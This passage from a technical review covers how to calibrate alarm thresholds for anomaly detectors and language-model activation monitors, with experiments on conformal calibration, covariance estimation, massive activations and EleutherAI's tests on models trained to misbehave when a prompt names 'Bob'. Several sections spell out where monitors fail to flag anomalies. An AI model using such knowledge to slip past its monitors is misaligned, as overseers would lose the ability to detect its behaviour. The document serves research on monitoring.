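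A weaker guarantee does hold for paired leave-one-out, by the argument behind a related method for prediction intervals. The argument compares every pair of cases among the n trusted cases and one new normal case. Each comparison uses a score fitted to the other n − 1 cases, and the case with the higher score wins. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm if the new case wins all but at most r − 1 of its n comparisons. If m of the n + 1 cases meet this condition, there are m(m − 1)/2 comparisons among them, each with at least one non-winner. So m(m − 1)/2 is at most m(r − 1), and m is at most 2r − 1. By exchangeability, the false-alarm probability is at most (2r − 1)/(n + 1).

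For large r, this is about twice the rate that a separate calibration set of the same size would guarantee, but the two rates are equal for r = 1, where the new case has to score higher than every trusted example. With 300 examples and a 1% target, the operator can use r = 2 and still fit each score on 299 examples.

Cross-conformal calibration saves computation by dividing the examples into, say, ten groups and leaving out one group at a time. Bootstrap calibration draws perhaps 100 samples of size n with replacement. Each sample omits about 37% of the examples, and an example's calibration score is the median (or another summary) of its scores from the fits that omitted it.

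| Scheme | Number of fits | Examples used in each calibration fit | Guarantee for a target α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration set | 1 | Fitting set only | At most α |
| Leave-one-out, one final fit | n + 1 | n − 1 | None unless one example barely changes the score |
| Leave-one-out, paired | n | n − 1 | Below 2α |
| Ten-fold cross-conformal | 10 or 11 | 90% | Approximate |
| Bootstrap | Often 100 | About 63% | Approximate |

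The guarantees in the table are marginal. The calibration-conditional bounds from earlier need independent calibration scores, and scores from overlapping fits are not independent.

### Tests on tabular data

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the schemes on eight public datasets with 223 to 11,183 rows and 6 to 166 features. Half of the normal rows served as trusted examples, and the ordinary method divided those rows further into fitting and calibration sets. They drew 25 sets of trusted examples per dataset and 100 test sets for each, with anomalies making up about a tenth of the test cases. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate limit of 10%.

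Replacing the split with paired leave-one-out or the paired bootstrap greatly increased detection on small datasets. On the smallest, a medical dataset with 223 rows, a nearest-neighbour detector found 7% of anomalies with the split, 60% with leave-one-out and 64% with the bootstrap. The split left about 55 calibration cases, so the smallest possible p-value was about 2%, which was often too large for the procedure to report anything. On a satellite dataset with 6,435 rows, the detection rate was 35% with the split and 37% with the bootstrap.

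The limit in these tests applied to the share of alarms that are false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. When one case in ten is an anomaly, a 10% share corresponds to false alarms on at most about 1.2% of normal cases. Allowing for random variation, the share stayed within the limit in every combination except one. The bootstrap with a single final fit exceeded it on the dataset with the most features (166), where 18.9% of its alarms were false, compared with 7.6% for the paired bootstrap. One failure can't establish a pattern, but it occurred in the version whose validity depends on the score being stable.

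The same group's Python package, nonconform, implements all these schemes. To demonstrate it, Hennhöfer and colleagues used a nine-feature dataset from the Space Shuttle and a detector called Isolation Forest, which scores points by how easily random cuts separate them from the rest. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 20% limit on the share of false alarms, 18% of alarms were false and the detector found 99% of anomalies. They also compared the schemes with 250, 500 and 1,000 normal examples over 50 random trials, and the size of the calibration set again limited what the split could detect. According to the documentation, some popular detectors don't work with any of these schemes because their scoring function isn't fixed after training.

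Small calibration sets also limit one standard correction for changed traffic, which gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) point out in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* that the smallest possible p-value for a new case is then its own weight divided by the total weight. With 100 calibration cases of weight 1 and a new case of weight 10, the p-value cannot fall below 10/110, or about 9%, however extreme the score. Randomising the p-value removes this limit, but a real anomaly may then be missed by chance. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead smooth the weighted calibration scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values but gives up the finite-sample guarantee.

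### Four or eight normal images

*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) sets alarm thresholds for factory inspection with only a handful of normal images. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, with its weights unchanged. The network computes 384 numbers for each of 1,369 small patches in an image. An image's score is the residual length after removing 64 principal components, averaged over the 14 most unusual patches.

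Thai and Nguyen used images from 15 categories of objects and materials in the MVTec collection and 12 in the VisA collection. They ranked anomalies using one, two, four and eight normal images per category, and tested thresholds using four and eight. They set the thresholds by leave-one-out calibration with a single final fit. They left the calibration images clean and corrupted the test images in four ways: random noise, blur, a change of brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression.

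With four calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5, so the monitor never raises an alarm at a target of 10% or less. At a target of 20%, it raises an alarm when a test image scores above all four calibration images. With eight calibration images and the same target, the test image must score above all eight, because 2/9 is more than 20%, and the expected false-alarm rate is 11.1%.

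| False-alarm rate at a 20% target | MVTec, 4 images | MVTec, 8 images | VisA, 4 images | VisA, 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without any change in the images | 20% | 11.1% | 20% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

Doubling the number of calibration images from four lowered the false-alarm rate under noise, but raised it from 1.7 to 2.5 times the expected rate. More images from the old conditions make the threshold stricter but provide no information about the new conditions. On VisA, every false-alarm rate was below the expected rate.

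Very small shifts in the scores were enough to raise the false-alarm rate. Noise raised normal scores by about 4% in the median MVTec category and hardly moved them in VisA. The median MVTec category's false-alarm rate rose by only 3.3 percentage points, but the pooled rate rose from 21.2% on clean images to 34.1%, so a minority of categories must account for most of the increase. The middle half of the categories ranged from 17% to 48%. Random variation in the calibration images alone, averaged over the five draws per category, would give a range of roughly 15% to 25%. The detection rate stayed near 88% under all four corruptions, so someone who checked only defective images would have missed the problem.

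Thai and Nguyen also tried the paired comparison. On clean MVTec images with four calibration images, it raised the false alarm rate from 21.2% to 25.7%. The single final fit had given a lower rate because new normal images score as less unusual when the score is fitted to four images than when it is fitted to three. By the tournament argument, the paired rate should average at most 20% if the images are exchangeable. With 75 calibration sets, chance could explain a couple of points of the excess but probably not all of it, so MVTec's normal training and test images may differ slightly even without corruption.

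### Thresholds for a category nobody has seen

If four images are too few, an operator could borrow normal images from other products. Thai and Nguyen tested whether such images could certify a threshold for a new category. They divided the other categories into three groups: one to supply reference scores, one to supply candidate thresholds, and one to test each candidate. The procedure kept the largest threshold whose upper confidence bound on false alarms, averaged over categories, was within the target.

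The minimum sample size is calculated as for single cases, but counting categories instead of cases. Even if the test categories produce no false alarms, certifying a false-alarm rate of 20%, 10% or 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 14, 29 or 59 independent categories. Thirteen are too few for 20%. Suppose a threshold works perfectly in 80% of categories and raises an alarm on every normal image in the rest. Thirteen random categories would then produce no false alarms 5.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

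These minimums apply to a single threshold chosen in advance and the tightest possible bound. The bound that Thai and Nguyen used allows for several reported targets and requires 60, 240 or 958 categories.

They had three or four categories for the final test. They ran 960 configurations, varying the source and target collections, the number of images, the target rate, the corruption and the way of choosing source images. None returned a usable threshold, and the lowest upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 95%. They acknowledge that this outcome was certain in advance. The 960 results amount to one result, because every configuration had the same shortage of categories. Even if they had moved nearly every available category into the final test, they would have had at most 13.

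More images of the known categories would not have shown whether the threshold fails on other categories. A thousand extra pictures of bottles would give a precise estimate of how often it fails on bottles, but no information about zips. In the example above, there is a 41% chance that four test categories include none of the bad kind, whether each category has ten images or a million.

When Thai and Nguyen instead counted each image as an independent case, they had 72 to 191 cases and found usable thresholds for 37% to 60% of the combinations of target category and calibration draw, depending on the collections. That certificate covers new images from the same mixture of known categories, but a new product needs a different guarantee.

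Borrowing calibration data worked reasonably well on average, though it came with no certificate. Thai and Nguyen pooled images from all the other categories, with the same corruption as the test images, and set the threshold by rank. They used a 5% false-alarm target, which can't be reached with only four or eight images. The average false-alarm rate was 7.5% within MVTec, 6.0% within VisA and 2.8% when MVTec images set the threshold for VisA. In that last case, the detection rate was only 17%. An operator who can tolerate occasional bad categories might accept these results, but would have to report the false-alarm rate as an observed average.

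### A calibration set of 150 images

Deng's experiment on factory images, used earlier to illustrate the binomial rule, is a cleaner test because the calibration and test images came from the same source. On the first dataset, Deng fitted each detector to 300 normal images, calibrated it on 150 others and measured false alarms on 200 more. For the 10% target, the threshold was the 142nd lowest of the 150 calibration scores. The false-alarm rate averaged 6.2% across all detectors and image types, close to the predicted 6.0%.

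The second dataset shows magnetic tiles. Deng fitted two detectors to just 16 normal images each and tested them on 786. The small fitting sets probably reduced detection, since both detectors found only about 37% of the defects. The only false-alarm rate above the target was 12.3%. Its confidence interval starts at 10.2%, so the size of the test set doesn't explain the excess. The other detector had a rate of 6.6% with the same division of the images, so a calibration set that is unlucky for one score can evidently be ordinary for another.

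150 images were too few to support a 1% target, and confidence falls quickly for stricter targets. Even with the threshold at the largest calibration score, confidence is 53% for a 0.5% target and 14% for a 0.1% target.

In a side experiment, one of seven runs of another detector failed because two quantities used to rescale the score were equal, so the rescaling divided by zero and the required scores were infinite or undefined. In most software, comparing an undefined number with a threshold returns "false", so a monitor would unintentionally raise no alarm on undefined scores.

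### Covariance estimates from a few dozen sentences

The tests so far concern having too few examples to set the threshold. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) isolates the problem of having too few to fit the score. The task was to recognise requests that a chatbot isn't built to handle. Talur et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with activations of 768 numbers, on five or ten example sentences per type of request.

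In the paper's most informative experiment, the model was fine-tuned on 60 sentences, and then only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance matrix was changed. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.85 with the same 60 sentences and 0.99 with about 30,000. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate rose from about 25% to 95%. The activations already contained the necessary information, but the covariance estimate from 60 sentences was too poor to make use of it. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 sentences, which is fewer than the number of dimensions.

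In practice the 30,000 sentences wouldn't exist, so Talur and colleagues compared shrinkage and a diagonal covariance matrix with the pseudoinverse. The table shows averages over 20 random draws with five sentences per type.

| Dataset | Sentences | AUROC, pseudoinverse | AUROC, diagonal | AUROC, shrinkage | False alarms at 95% detection, pseudoinverse | False alarms at 95% detection, shrinkage |
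|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 66% | 16% |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 57% | 30% |
| ROSTD, 12 types | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 36% | 19% |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 23% | 22% |

The gains were large with 15 to 60 sentences and almost vanished with 750. With 1,500 sentences, shrinkage made no difference. The diagonal matrix did about as well as shrinkage, which suggests that most of the gain comes from avoiding the pseudoinverse rather than from the choice of replacement.

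Shrinkage makes the Mahalanobis score usable, but not clearly better than the alternatives. A simple score based on the classifier's outputs reached 0.94 on the 60-sentence task, and its difference from the Mahalanobis score was well within the variation between draws. Talur and colleagues chose each threshold using the labelled test cases, so the false-alarm figures show what a well-placed threshold could achieve. An operator with only five sentences per type would use them all to fit the score and have none left for setting the threshold.

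### Chi-squared thresholds on image features

An older experiment tried to set the threshold without any calibration data. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, extracted features from the MVTec images with two sizes of EfficientNet, a network trained on ordinary photographs. They estimated a mean and a shrunk covariance matrix for each category and calculated the threshold from the chi-squared distribution.

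At first this failed completely. With a target of 0.3%, the smaller network raised false alarms on 99.8% of normal images. They then enlarged the fitting sets with altered copies of the images, such as rotated ones, and got these rates:

| Target false-alarm rate | Smaller network, 192 features | Smaller network, leading components only | Larger network, 272 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 30.4% | 17.9% | 66.1% |
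| 4.6% | 19.3% | 10.1% | 56.0% |
| 0.3% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 44.7% |
| 0.006% | 9.3% | 1.9% | 35.7% |

The smaller network's false-alarm rate matches the target at 31.7% but falls far too slowly as the target drops, and is still 13.5% when the target is 0.3%. Rippel and colleagues considered the threshold sensible for this network, which seems generous. A developer who checked only the 31.7% target would have been badly misled. The failure fits the theory, since the chi-squared rule assumes a known covariance and Gaussian features, and altered copies of one image are not independent examples. The experiment can't separate these causes.

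The larger network had the worst false-alarm rates but the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.932. When Rippel and colleagues kept only its lowest-variance directions, which together hold 1% of the normal variance, the AUROC was 0.961, almost the same as with all directions. Keeping only the leading directions, which hold 99% of the variance, gave 0.934. On these images, then, the low-variance directions were the most useful for detection, but they are also where an error in the estimated variance does the most damage to a chi-squared threshold. Keeping only the leading directions reduced false alarms in the smaller network as well, but cut its AUROC to 0.903.

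### From labelled benchmarks to language models

In all these experiments, researchers knew in advance which cases were normal, so they could count false alarms directly and redraw the calibration set many times. Few operators of language-model monitors can do either, though repeated redrawing is the only way to tell an unlucky set from a faulty method. The benchmarks are good evidence that the rank calculations work on real network features when the cases come from one source, and that a small change in the inputs can make them fail.

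Labels don't show what set off an alarm, however. Deng checked whether the image regions behind each alarm overlapped the marked defect. For one detector and image type, they did in 97% of alarms. But when Deng swapped in defect outlines from other images, the share of defective images with both an alarm and an overlap fell only from 68.7% to 68.0%. The defects tend to occur in the same place, so the overlap was not evidence that the detector had responded to them. Similarly, a monitor that flags known examples of misbehaviour may be responding to differences in topic or length.

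The anomalies also differ from the hardest ones for a language model. Scratches and off-topic requests are visible in the input itself, whereas Christiano's proposal concerns ordinary-looking inputs that the model handles by an unusual mechanism. The activations here are smaller, with 192 to 768 numbers instead of 4,096, and each image or sentence is one case, so no one had to combine thousands of token scores.

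The category problem is likely to be worse for language models, because nobody has a list of what people use them for, whereas a factory has a list of its products and MVTec has 15 categories. An operator with 300 trusted conversations therefore can't easily tell whether they represent 300 independent kinds of use or a dozen.

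## Measurements of whether activations fit the assumptions

A threshold taken from the chi-squared or F distribution gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the activations are Gaussian. Class-based Mahalanobis scores also assume that every class of normal input has the same covariance matrix. Measurements on trained networks often contradict both assumptions. Many image classifiers have heavy-tailed activations whose spread differs from class to class, and in the middle layers of some language models one or two directions contain most of the variance. A threshold set by ranking calibration scores keeps its average false-alarm rate even when these assumptions fail, but the detector can then miss many more anomalies and concentrate its false alarms on one kind of normal input.

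### Gaussian shape and shared covariance

The length of an activation provides a simple check. If x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance eigenvalues λᵢ, its squared length has

mean Σᵢ λᵢ + ‖μ‖² and variance Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ),

where μᵢ is the component of the mean along the i-th principal direction. When many directions share the variance, their random fluctuations largely cancel out, so all activations have nearly the same length. With 1,024 directions of variance 1 and a mean of zero, the length averages 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

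In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Mahalanobis score on 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For one of them, SwinV2-B (d = 1,024), they fitted a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix to activations from more than a million training images, then drew artificial activations from the fitted Gaussians. The lengths of the artificial activations varied little, while those of the real ones had heavy tails and differed widely both within and between classes. With so many images, estimation error can't explain the difference.

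They also compared the quantiles of the activations along three directions with Gaussian quantiles. SwinV2 and another network, DeiT3, again had much heavier tails. Although this check can reveal a poor fit, passing it doesn't show that the activations are jointly Gaussian. In high dimensions, most one-dimensional projections look roughly Gaussian whatever the joint distribution is, provided the lengths of the activation vectors barely vary and many directions share the variance.

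The exception was a vision transformer (ViT) trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Its lengths and quantiles were close to the Gaussian prediction. However, another ViT with the same architecture and pretrained weights, fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentations, had heavy tails. Developers therefore have to check each trained network rather than rely on its architecture.

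To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein compared each class's covariance Σ_c with the shared matrix Σ. They computed the average of (uᵀAu)² over random unit directions u, where

A = Σ^(−1/2)(Σ_c − Σ)Σ^(−1/2).

This score is the mean squared relative error in the variance. SwinV2's score of 0.26 means that a class's variance typically differs from the shared variance by about 51%, and a score of 0.05 means a difference of about 22%. With over a thousand images per class, sampling error would add only about 0.002 to the score if the activations were Gaussian.

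The table shows these scores before and after dividing every activation by its length. The detection rates are averages over five sets of anomalous images at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Network | Deviation score, original | Deviation score, normalized | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| ViT-B, second version | 0.14 | 0.07 | 45.8% | 61.8% |
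| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.4% | 73.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 60.2% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 74.5% | 79.0% |

EVA02-B's classes fit a shared covariance far worse than the augreg network's, yet EVA02-B detected as many anomalies even without normalization, so good detection is weak evidence that the assumptions hold.

### What normalizing the length repairs

Müller and Hein found that, in every network they examined except the augreg ones, activations with small norms got low anomaly scores whether or not the image was anomalous. When they halved the norm of every anomalous activation in SwinV2, all the anomalies passed as normal, as a vector of zeros would have. When they doubled the norms, the monitor caught every anomaly.

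The Mahalanobis score can miss images of a single colour or simple noise because they often produce activation vectors with small norms, which can look normal. With SwinV2, the score missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 sets of such images. Normalizing the activations reduced this to zero sets.

Normalization raised the average detection rate in 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers, whose lengths were already well behaved. The average over all 44 rose from 57.5% to 65.1%.

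The chi-squared quantile can still be wrong when ranking improves. Müller and Hein placed each threshold so that 5% of normal images scored above it, and did not test thresholds from the chi-squared distribution. In high dimensions, a small error in the variance can greatly change the false-alarm rate of such a threshold. With d = 1,024, the chi-squared threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 1,132. If one class has 10% more variance than the shared covariance implies, its scores average 1,126 and about 45% of its normal images raise an alarm. An error of that size would add only 0.01 to the class's deviation score, while SwinV2 still scores 0.12 after normalization. With over a million fitting examples, the F threshold would be practically the same as the chi-squared threshold.

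Heavy tails also violate the assumptions of Robinson and Latimer's theorem for shrunk scores. If the scores are heavy-tailed too, a Pareto extrapolation is less certain. A ranked threshold keeps its false-alarm rate under heavy tails, but on SwinV2 it would have missed many anomalies that the normalized score catches.

Another option is to train the network to fit the assumptions, as Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues do in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023). They point out that nothing in ordinary classifier training makes activations Gaussian, and that one class often contains several clusters, such as views of an object from different angles. Their method splits such classes into clusters during training, makes each cluster more compact, and then converts Mahalanobis distances into probabilities with the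 chi-squared distribution. But it splits a class only if the network misclassifies too many of its images, so a class that is easy to recognise can stay non-Gaussian. The method also requires retraining, which is rarely practical for someone adding a monitor to an existing language model.

### Massive activations

Language models have a more extreme irregularity, in which a few coordinates of a few tokens can be thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers usually call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks these values through the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The models had no massive activations before training. By the end, the largest value was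 83 times the median in the smallest model (14 million parameters), 2,350 times in a model with 1.4 billion, and 3,200 times in the largest (12 billion). The ratios were highest in the middle layers, where monitors often read activations, and varied by only 4% to 7% across ten text samples.

Massive activations mostly occur at the first token, or at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) connects them with "attention sinks". A token's attention weights on earlier tokens must add up to one, so when nothing earlier is relevant, the model puts the spare weight on a token with little content. During training, gradients from many later tokens accumulate at that token. The normalization step at the start of each layer divides these gradients by the overall size of the token's activation, so a large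 activation keeps them small.

Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights during training, limited this growth in their experiments. When they switched it off near the peak, the overall scale of the activations kept rising. Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three training runs of the same 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in the random seed had no coordinate in common among their top three. The position of the affected token also varied between runs, so a developer has to locate both the coordinates and the token position in each model.

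Massive activations can change the covariance drastically. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured 25 language models and found that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Other models, including Llama, needed hundreds. The largest values were about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Some of this difference may come from the choice of tokens, because the study recorded activations only at nouns, verbs and adjectives. If a model's tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of the text, the massive activation may sit on that marker, and the study would have missed it.

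Suppose a simplified version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has d = 1,536, processes conversations of 1,000 tokens each. One coordinate equals 8,000 at the first token and zero at every other token, and the other 1,535 coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. The first coordinate then has a variance of about 64,000, which is 98% of the total variance.

If the developer knows this covariance exactly, ordinary tokens have an average Mahalanobis score of 1,535. First tokens average 2,534 because the unusual coordinate adds 999 to their score, and it would add the same amount whether its value was 8,000 or 80. For a false-alarm rate of 1% per conversation, the chi-squared rule puts the threshold on the highest token score at about 1,784, so every conversation would raise an alarm at its first token.

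A ranked threshold avoids that. It would be about 2,666, which only 1% of first tokens exceed. But a later token would have to shift by about 34 units of normal spread to be detected half the time, compared with 16 if the monitor ignored first tokens. The false-alarm rate would be correct, and the operator could not tell from the calibration scores that detection power had been lost. A Pareto fit to the highest score in each conversation would have the same problem, because it would describe the tail of the first tokens' scores.

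The remedies for small samples can make matters worse:

- Shrinkage pulls every variance toward the average, which is now about 43 instead of 1. With ρ = 0.1, a departure of 1 unit in a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds only 0.2 to the score. It added about 9 in the earlier example, where the average variance was 1.
- Keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance, as Venkataramanan and colleagues do, would keep just one. The score would then depend almost entirely on whether a token came first.
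- A diagonal covariance fitted to 300 random tokens has a 74% chance of including no first token. The unusual coordinate would seem never to vary, so first tokens would get enormous or undefined scores.

Excluding the affected tokens from both fitting and monitoring avoids all three problems, but the monitor then can't detect anomalies that appear only at those tokens.

### Effective rank

The findings of Li and Subramani suggest that some activations occupy very few dimensions, but another measurement seems to show the opposite. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) calculated the effective rank, which counts how many directions the activations use, giving less weight to directions with little spread. If pₖ is the k-th singular value of the centred activations divided by the sum of all of them, then

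effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

This quantity equals d if the spread is the same in every direction and 1 if all the spread is in one direction. The measurements used 10 million activations from each position studied. In the table, the residual stream is the running activation that each layer adds to, and the attention output is what a layer's attention step adds.

| Middle layer of model, type of text | Dimension | Effective rank, attention output | Effective rank, residual stream |
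|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed English | 4,096 | 2,506 | 3,611 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 | 3,140 |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 4,096 | 2,410 | 2,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 | 2,327 |
| GPT-2, mixed English | 768 | 515 | 656 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the effective rank as about 60% of the dimensions for attention outputs and 90% for the residual stream. Qwen3-8B's residual stream is well below 90%, and its effective rank is much lower on code than on Chinese text, so a covariance estimated on one kind of text may fit another poorly.

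Both studies include GPT-2, but almost all of its variance is in one or two directions in one study, while its effective rank is 656 out of 768 in the other. One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, which probably removed most tokens with massive activations. Another is that effective rank is calculated from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while explained variance uses their squares. For example, if one of 4,096 directions has 100 times the standard deviation of the others, it contains 71% of the variance, but the effective rank is still about 3,760.

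A low effective rank makes some estimates easier than d suggests. A few hundred examples can locate one or two dominant directions accurately. If attention outputs filled only 2,506 dimensions, the F law would need just over 2,506 fitting examples instead of more than 4,096, but 300 examples are too few in either case. A low effective rank also helps only scores that drop or shrink the low-variance directions.

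Dropping low-variance directions is safer at some positions than at others. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations at one position with zeros, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then restored the leading directions step by step. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring 39% of the directions undid 99% of the damage for attention outputs, but the residual stream required 97% of its directions. The model therefore uses nearly all directions of its residual stream, and a monitor that ignores the low-variance ones could miss changes that affect the model's behaviour.

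### Random noise as a null model

The measurements are also relevant to *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using random-matrix theory as the reference for a monitor. It detects false statements and unfamiliar inputs from the eigenvalues of recent activations. The method stacks the activations of consecutive tokens, joining several layers end to end, and measures how far the eigenvalues are from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution expected for pure noise.

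Ettori and colleagues argue in three steps that the law suits language models. Layer normalization centres each activation and fixes its variance, weight decay and the usual optimizers make the coordinates only weakly correlated, and layers are wide enough for a theorem about large matrices to apply. They conclude that noise is a good baseline, and that activations move toward it when the model makes something up.

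They confuse two kinds of variance in the first step. Layer normalization fixes the variance across the coordinates of one token, but the Marchenko–Pastur law, in the form they use, requires each coordinate to have the same variance across tokens. A normalized activation can still have nearly all its size in one coordinate. McClendon and colleagues explain that many models normalize only the input of each layer, so the residual stream itself can keep growing. The second step conflicts with the dominant directions that Li and Subramani measured. Consecutive tokens also aren't independent, and neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

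For 50 tokens and eight layers of 4,096 numbers each, the law predicts that the largest nonzero eigenvalue is only about 17% above the smallest. The measured eigenvalues differ far more than that, even in Llama's residual stream, where the inequality is milder.

The distance from noise can still be a useful feature. Ettori and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on labelled examples, using this distance and other eigenvalue statistics as inputs. It achieved AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 for false statements and 0.85 to 0.96 for unfamiliar questions. Many of the "false" answers were responses to questions unrelated to the accompanying passage, so the network may partly have learned to recognise mismatched questions.

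However, the law can't provide a threshold. In Ettori and colleagues' data, true answers were further from the noise baseline than false ones, so the baseline describes the anomalies better than it describes normal behaviour. They would still need a calibration set of normal conversations.

### A correct average over unequal groups

Even a ranked threshold guarantees only the overall false-alarm rate, which can hide differences between classes. Müller and Hein found that at an overall rate of 5% on SwinV2, all the false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the other 366 had none. If the classes were equally large, those 634 had an average rate of 7.9%. With 50 test images per class, as in ImageNet's standard validation set, an equal rate in every class would leave only about 77 classes without false alarms by chance. After normalization, the false alarms came from 728 classes.

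The imbalance can be much worse with fewer, more distinct groups. Suppose 90% of normal conversations are general chat, with scores averaging 100, and 10% are about code, with scores averaging 118. Scores in both groups are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and anomalies score 30 points higher than normal conversations in the same group. A threshold of about 131.3 then gives an overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

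| | General chat | Code |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate at the shared threshold | 0.09% | 9.2% |
| Detection rate at the shared threshold | 45% | 95% |
| Detection rate with a separate 1% threshold for each group | 75% | 75% |

Out of 10,000 normal conversations, the monitor raises the intended 100 false alarms, but 92 of them are on conversations about code, so programmers would find it unusable. The code conversations also push the threshold up, which causes the monitor to miss more than half of the anomalies in general chat. If code grew to 20% of traffic, the overall false alarm rate would nearly double.

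More calibration data would make the estimate of the shared threshold more precise but wouldn't change any of this. The operator has to either label the groups and compare their rates, or subtract each group's average from its scores, which would remove the problem completely in this example. But with only about 30 code conversations among 300 trusted ones, the operator couldn't certify a rate below 9.5% for code.

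## Tests of language-model monitors at thresholds fixed in advance

To test a threshold's false-alarm guarantee, researchers have to fix the threshold before they score the test cases. Studies of activation monitors often skip this step and report only how well the scores rank cases. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) fixed thresholds in advance for monitors on four benchmarks. On two of them, the activation monitors kept false alarms within the target but missed between a fifth and a half of the cases they should have caught. On the third, false alarms reached nearly twice the target, and the fourth had too few normal cases for any threshold.

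### Good and bad rankings of odd behaviour

Johnston and colleagues, working with the research group EleutherAI, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named a character like Bob. They fitted their main detectors only to trusted examples, which combined the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because the detectors were responding to the name itself.

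The tests used the Mahalanobis distance at each layer, a neighbour-based score called the local outlier factor, and versions of both computed on other features, such as estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Among scores that used activations, the choice made little difference. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

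Johnston and colleagues had few trusted examples relative to the dimension of the activations, so for one score they kept only the directions in which the trusted activations varied. This score compares a Gaussian fitted to trusted data with another fitted to unlabelled test data. Like a score that uses the pseudoinverse, it ignores any departure in the other directions.

The table shows the AUROC of the detectors that used trusted examples alone.

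| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns overstate achievable performance, because picking the best detector would have required labelled anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama across all tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that such methods may be good enough only where the stakes are low.

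In *MAD research update 2*, on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging. Llama's odd behaviour was weaker than Mistral's on the non-arithmetic tasks, but the detectors missed it even on some tasks where it was unmistakable. Detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and they were closer together in Llama. EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

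None of these results involves a threshold. The AUROC compares hard Alice questions with hard Bob questions, so it would be the same even if every hard question scored far above the easy ones. A threshold set on easy questions would then flag every hard question. This could easily have happened on a set of science questions, where the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

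*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also reports ROC results for an activation detector without a separate calibration step. It proposes a rule for deployment based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band, but this band is too wide for low false-alarm targets. With 300 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, a threshold aimed at a 1% false-alarm rate guarantees only that the rate is at most 8.8%.

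### A 10% target with 200 examples

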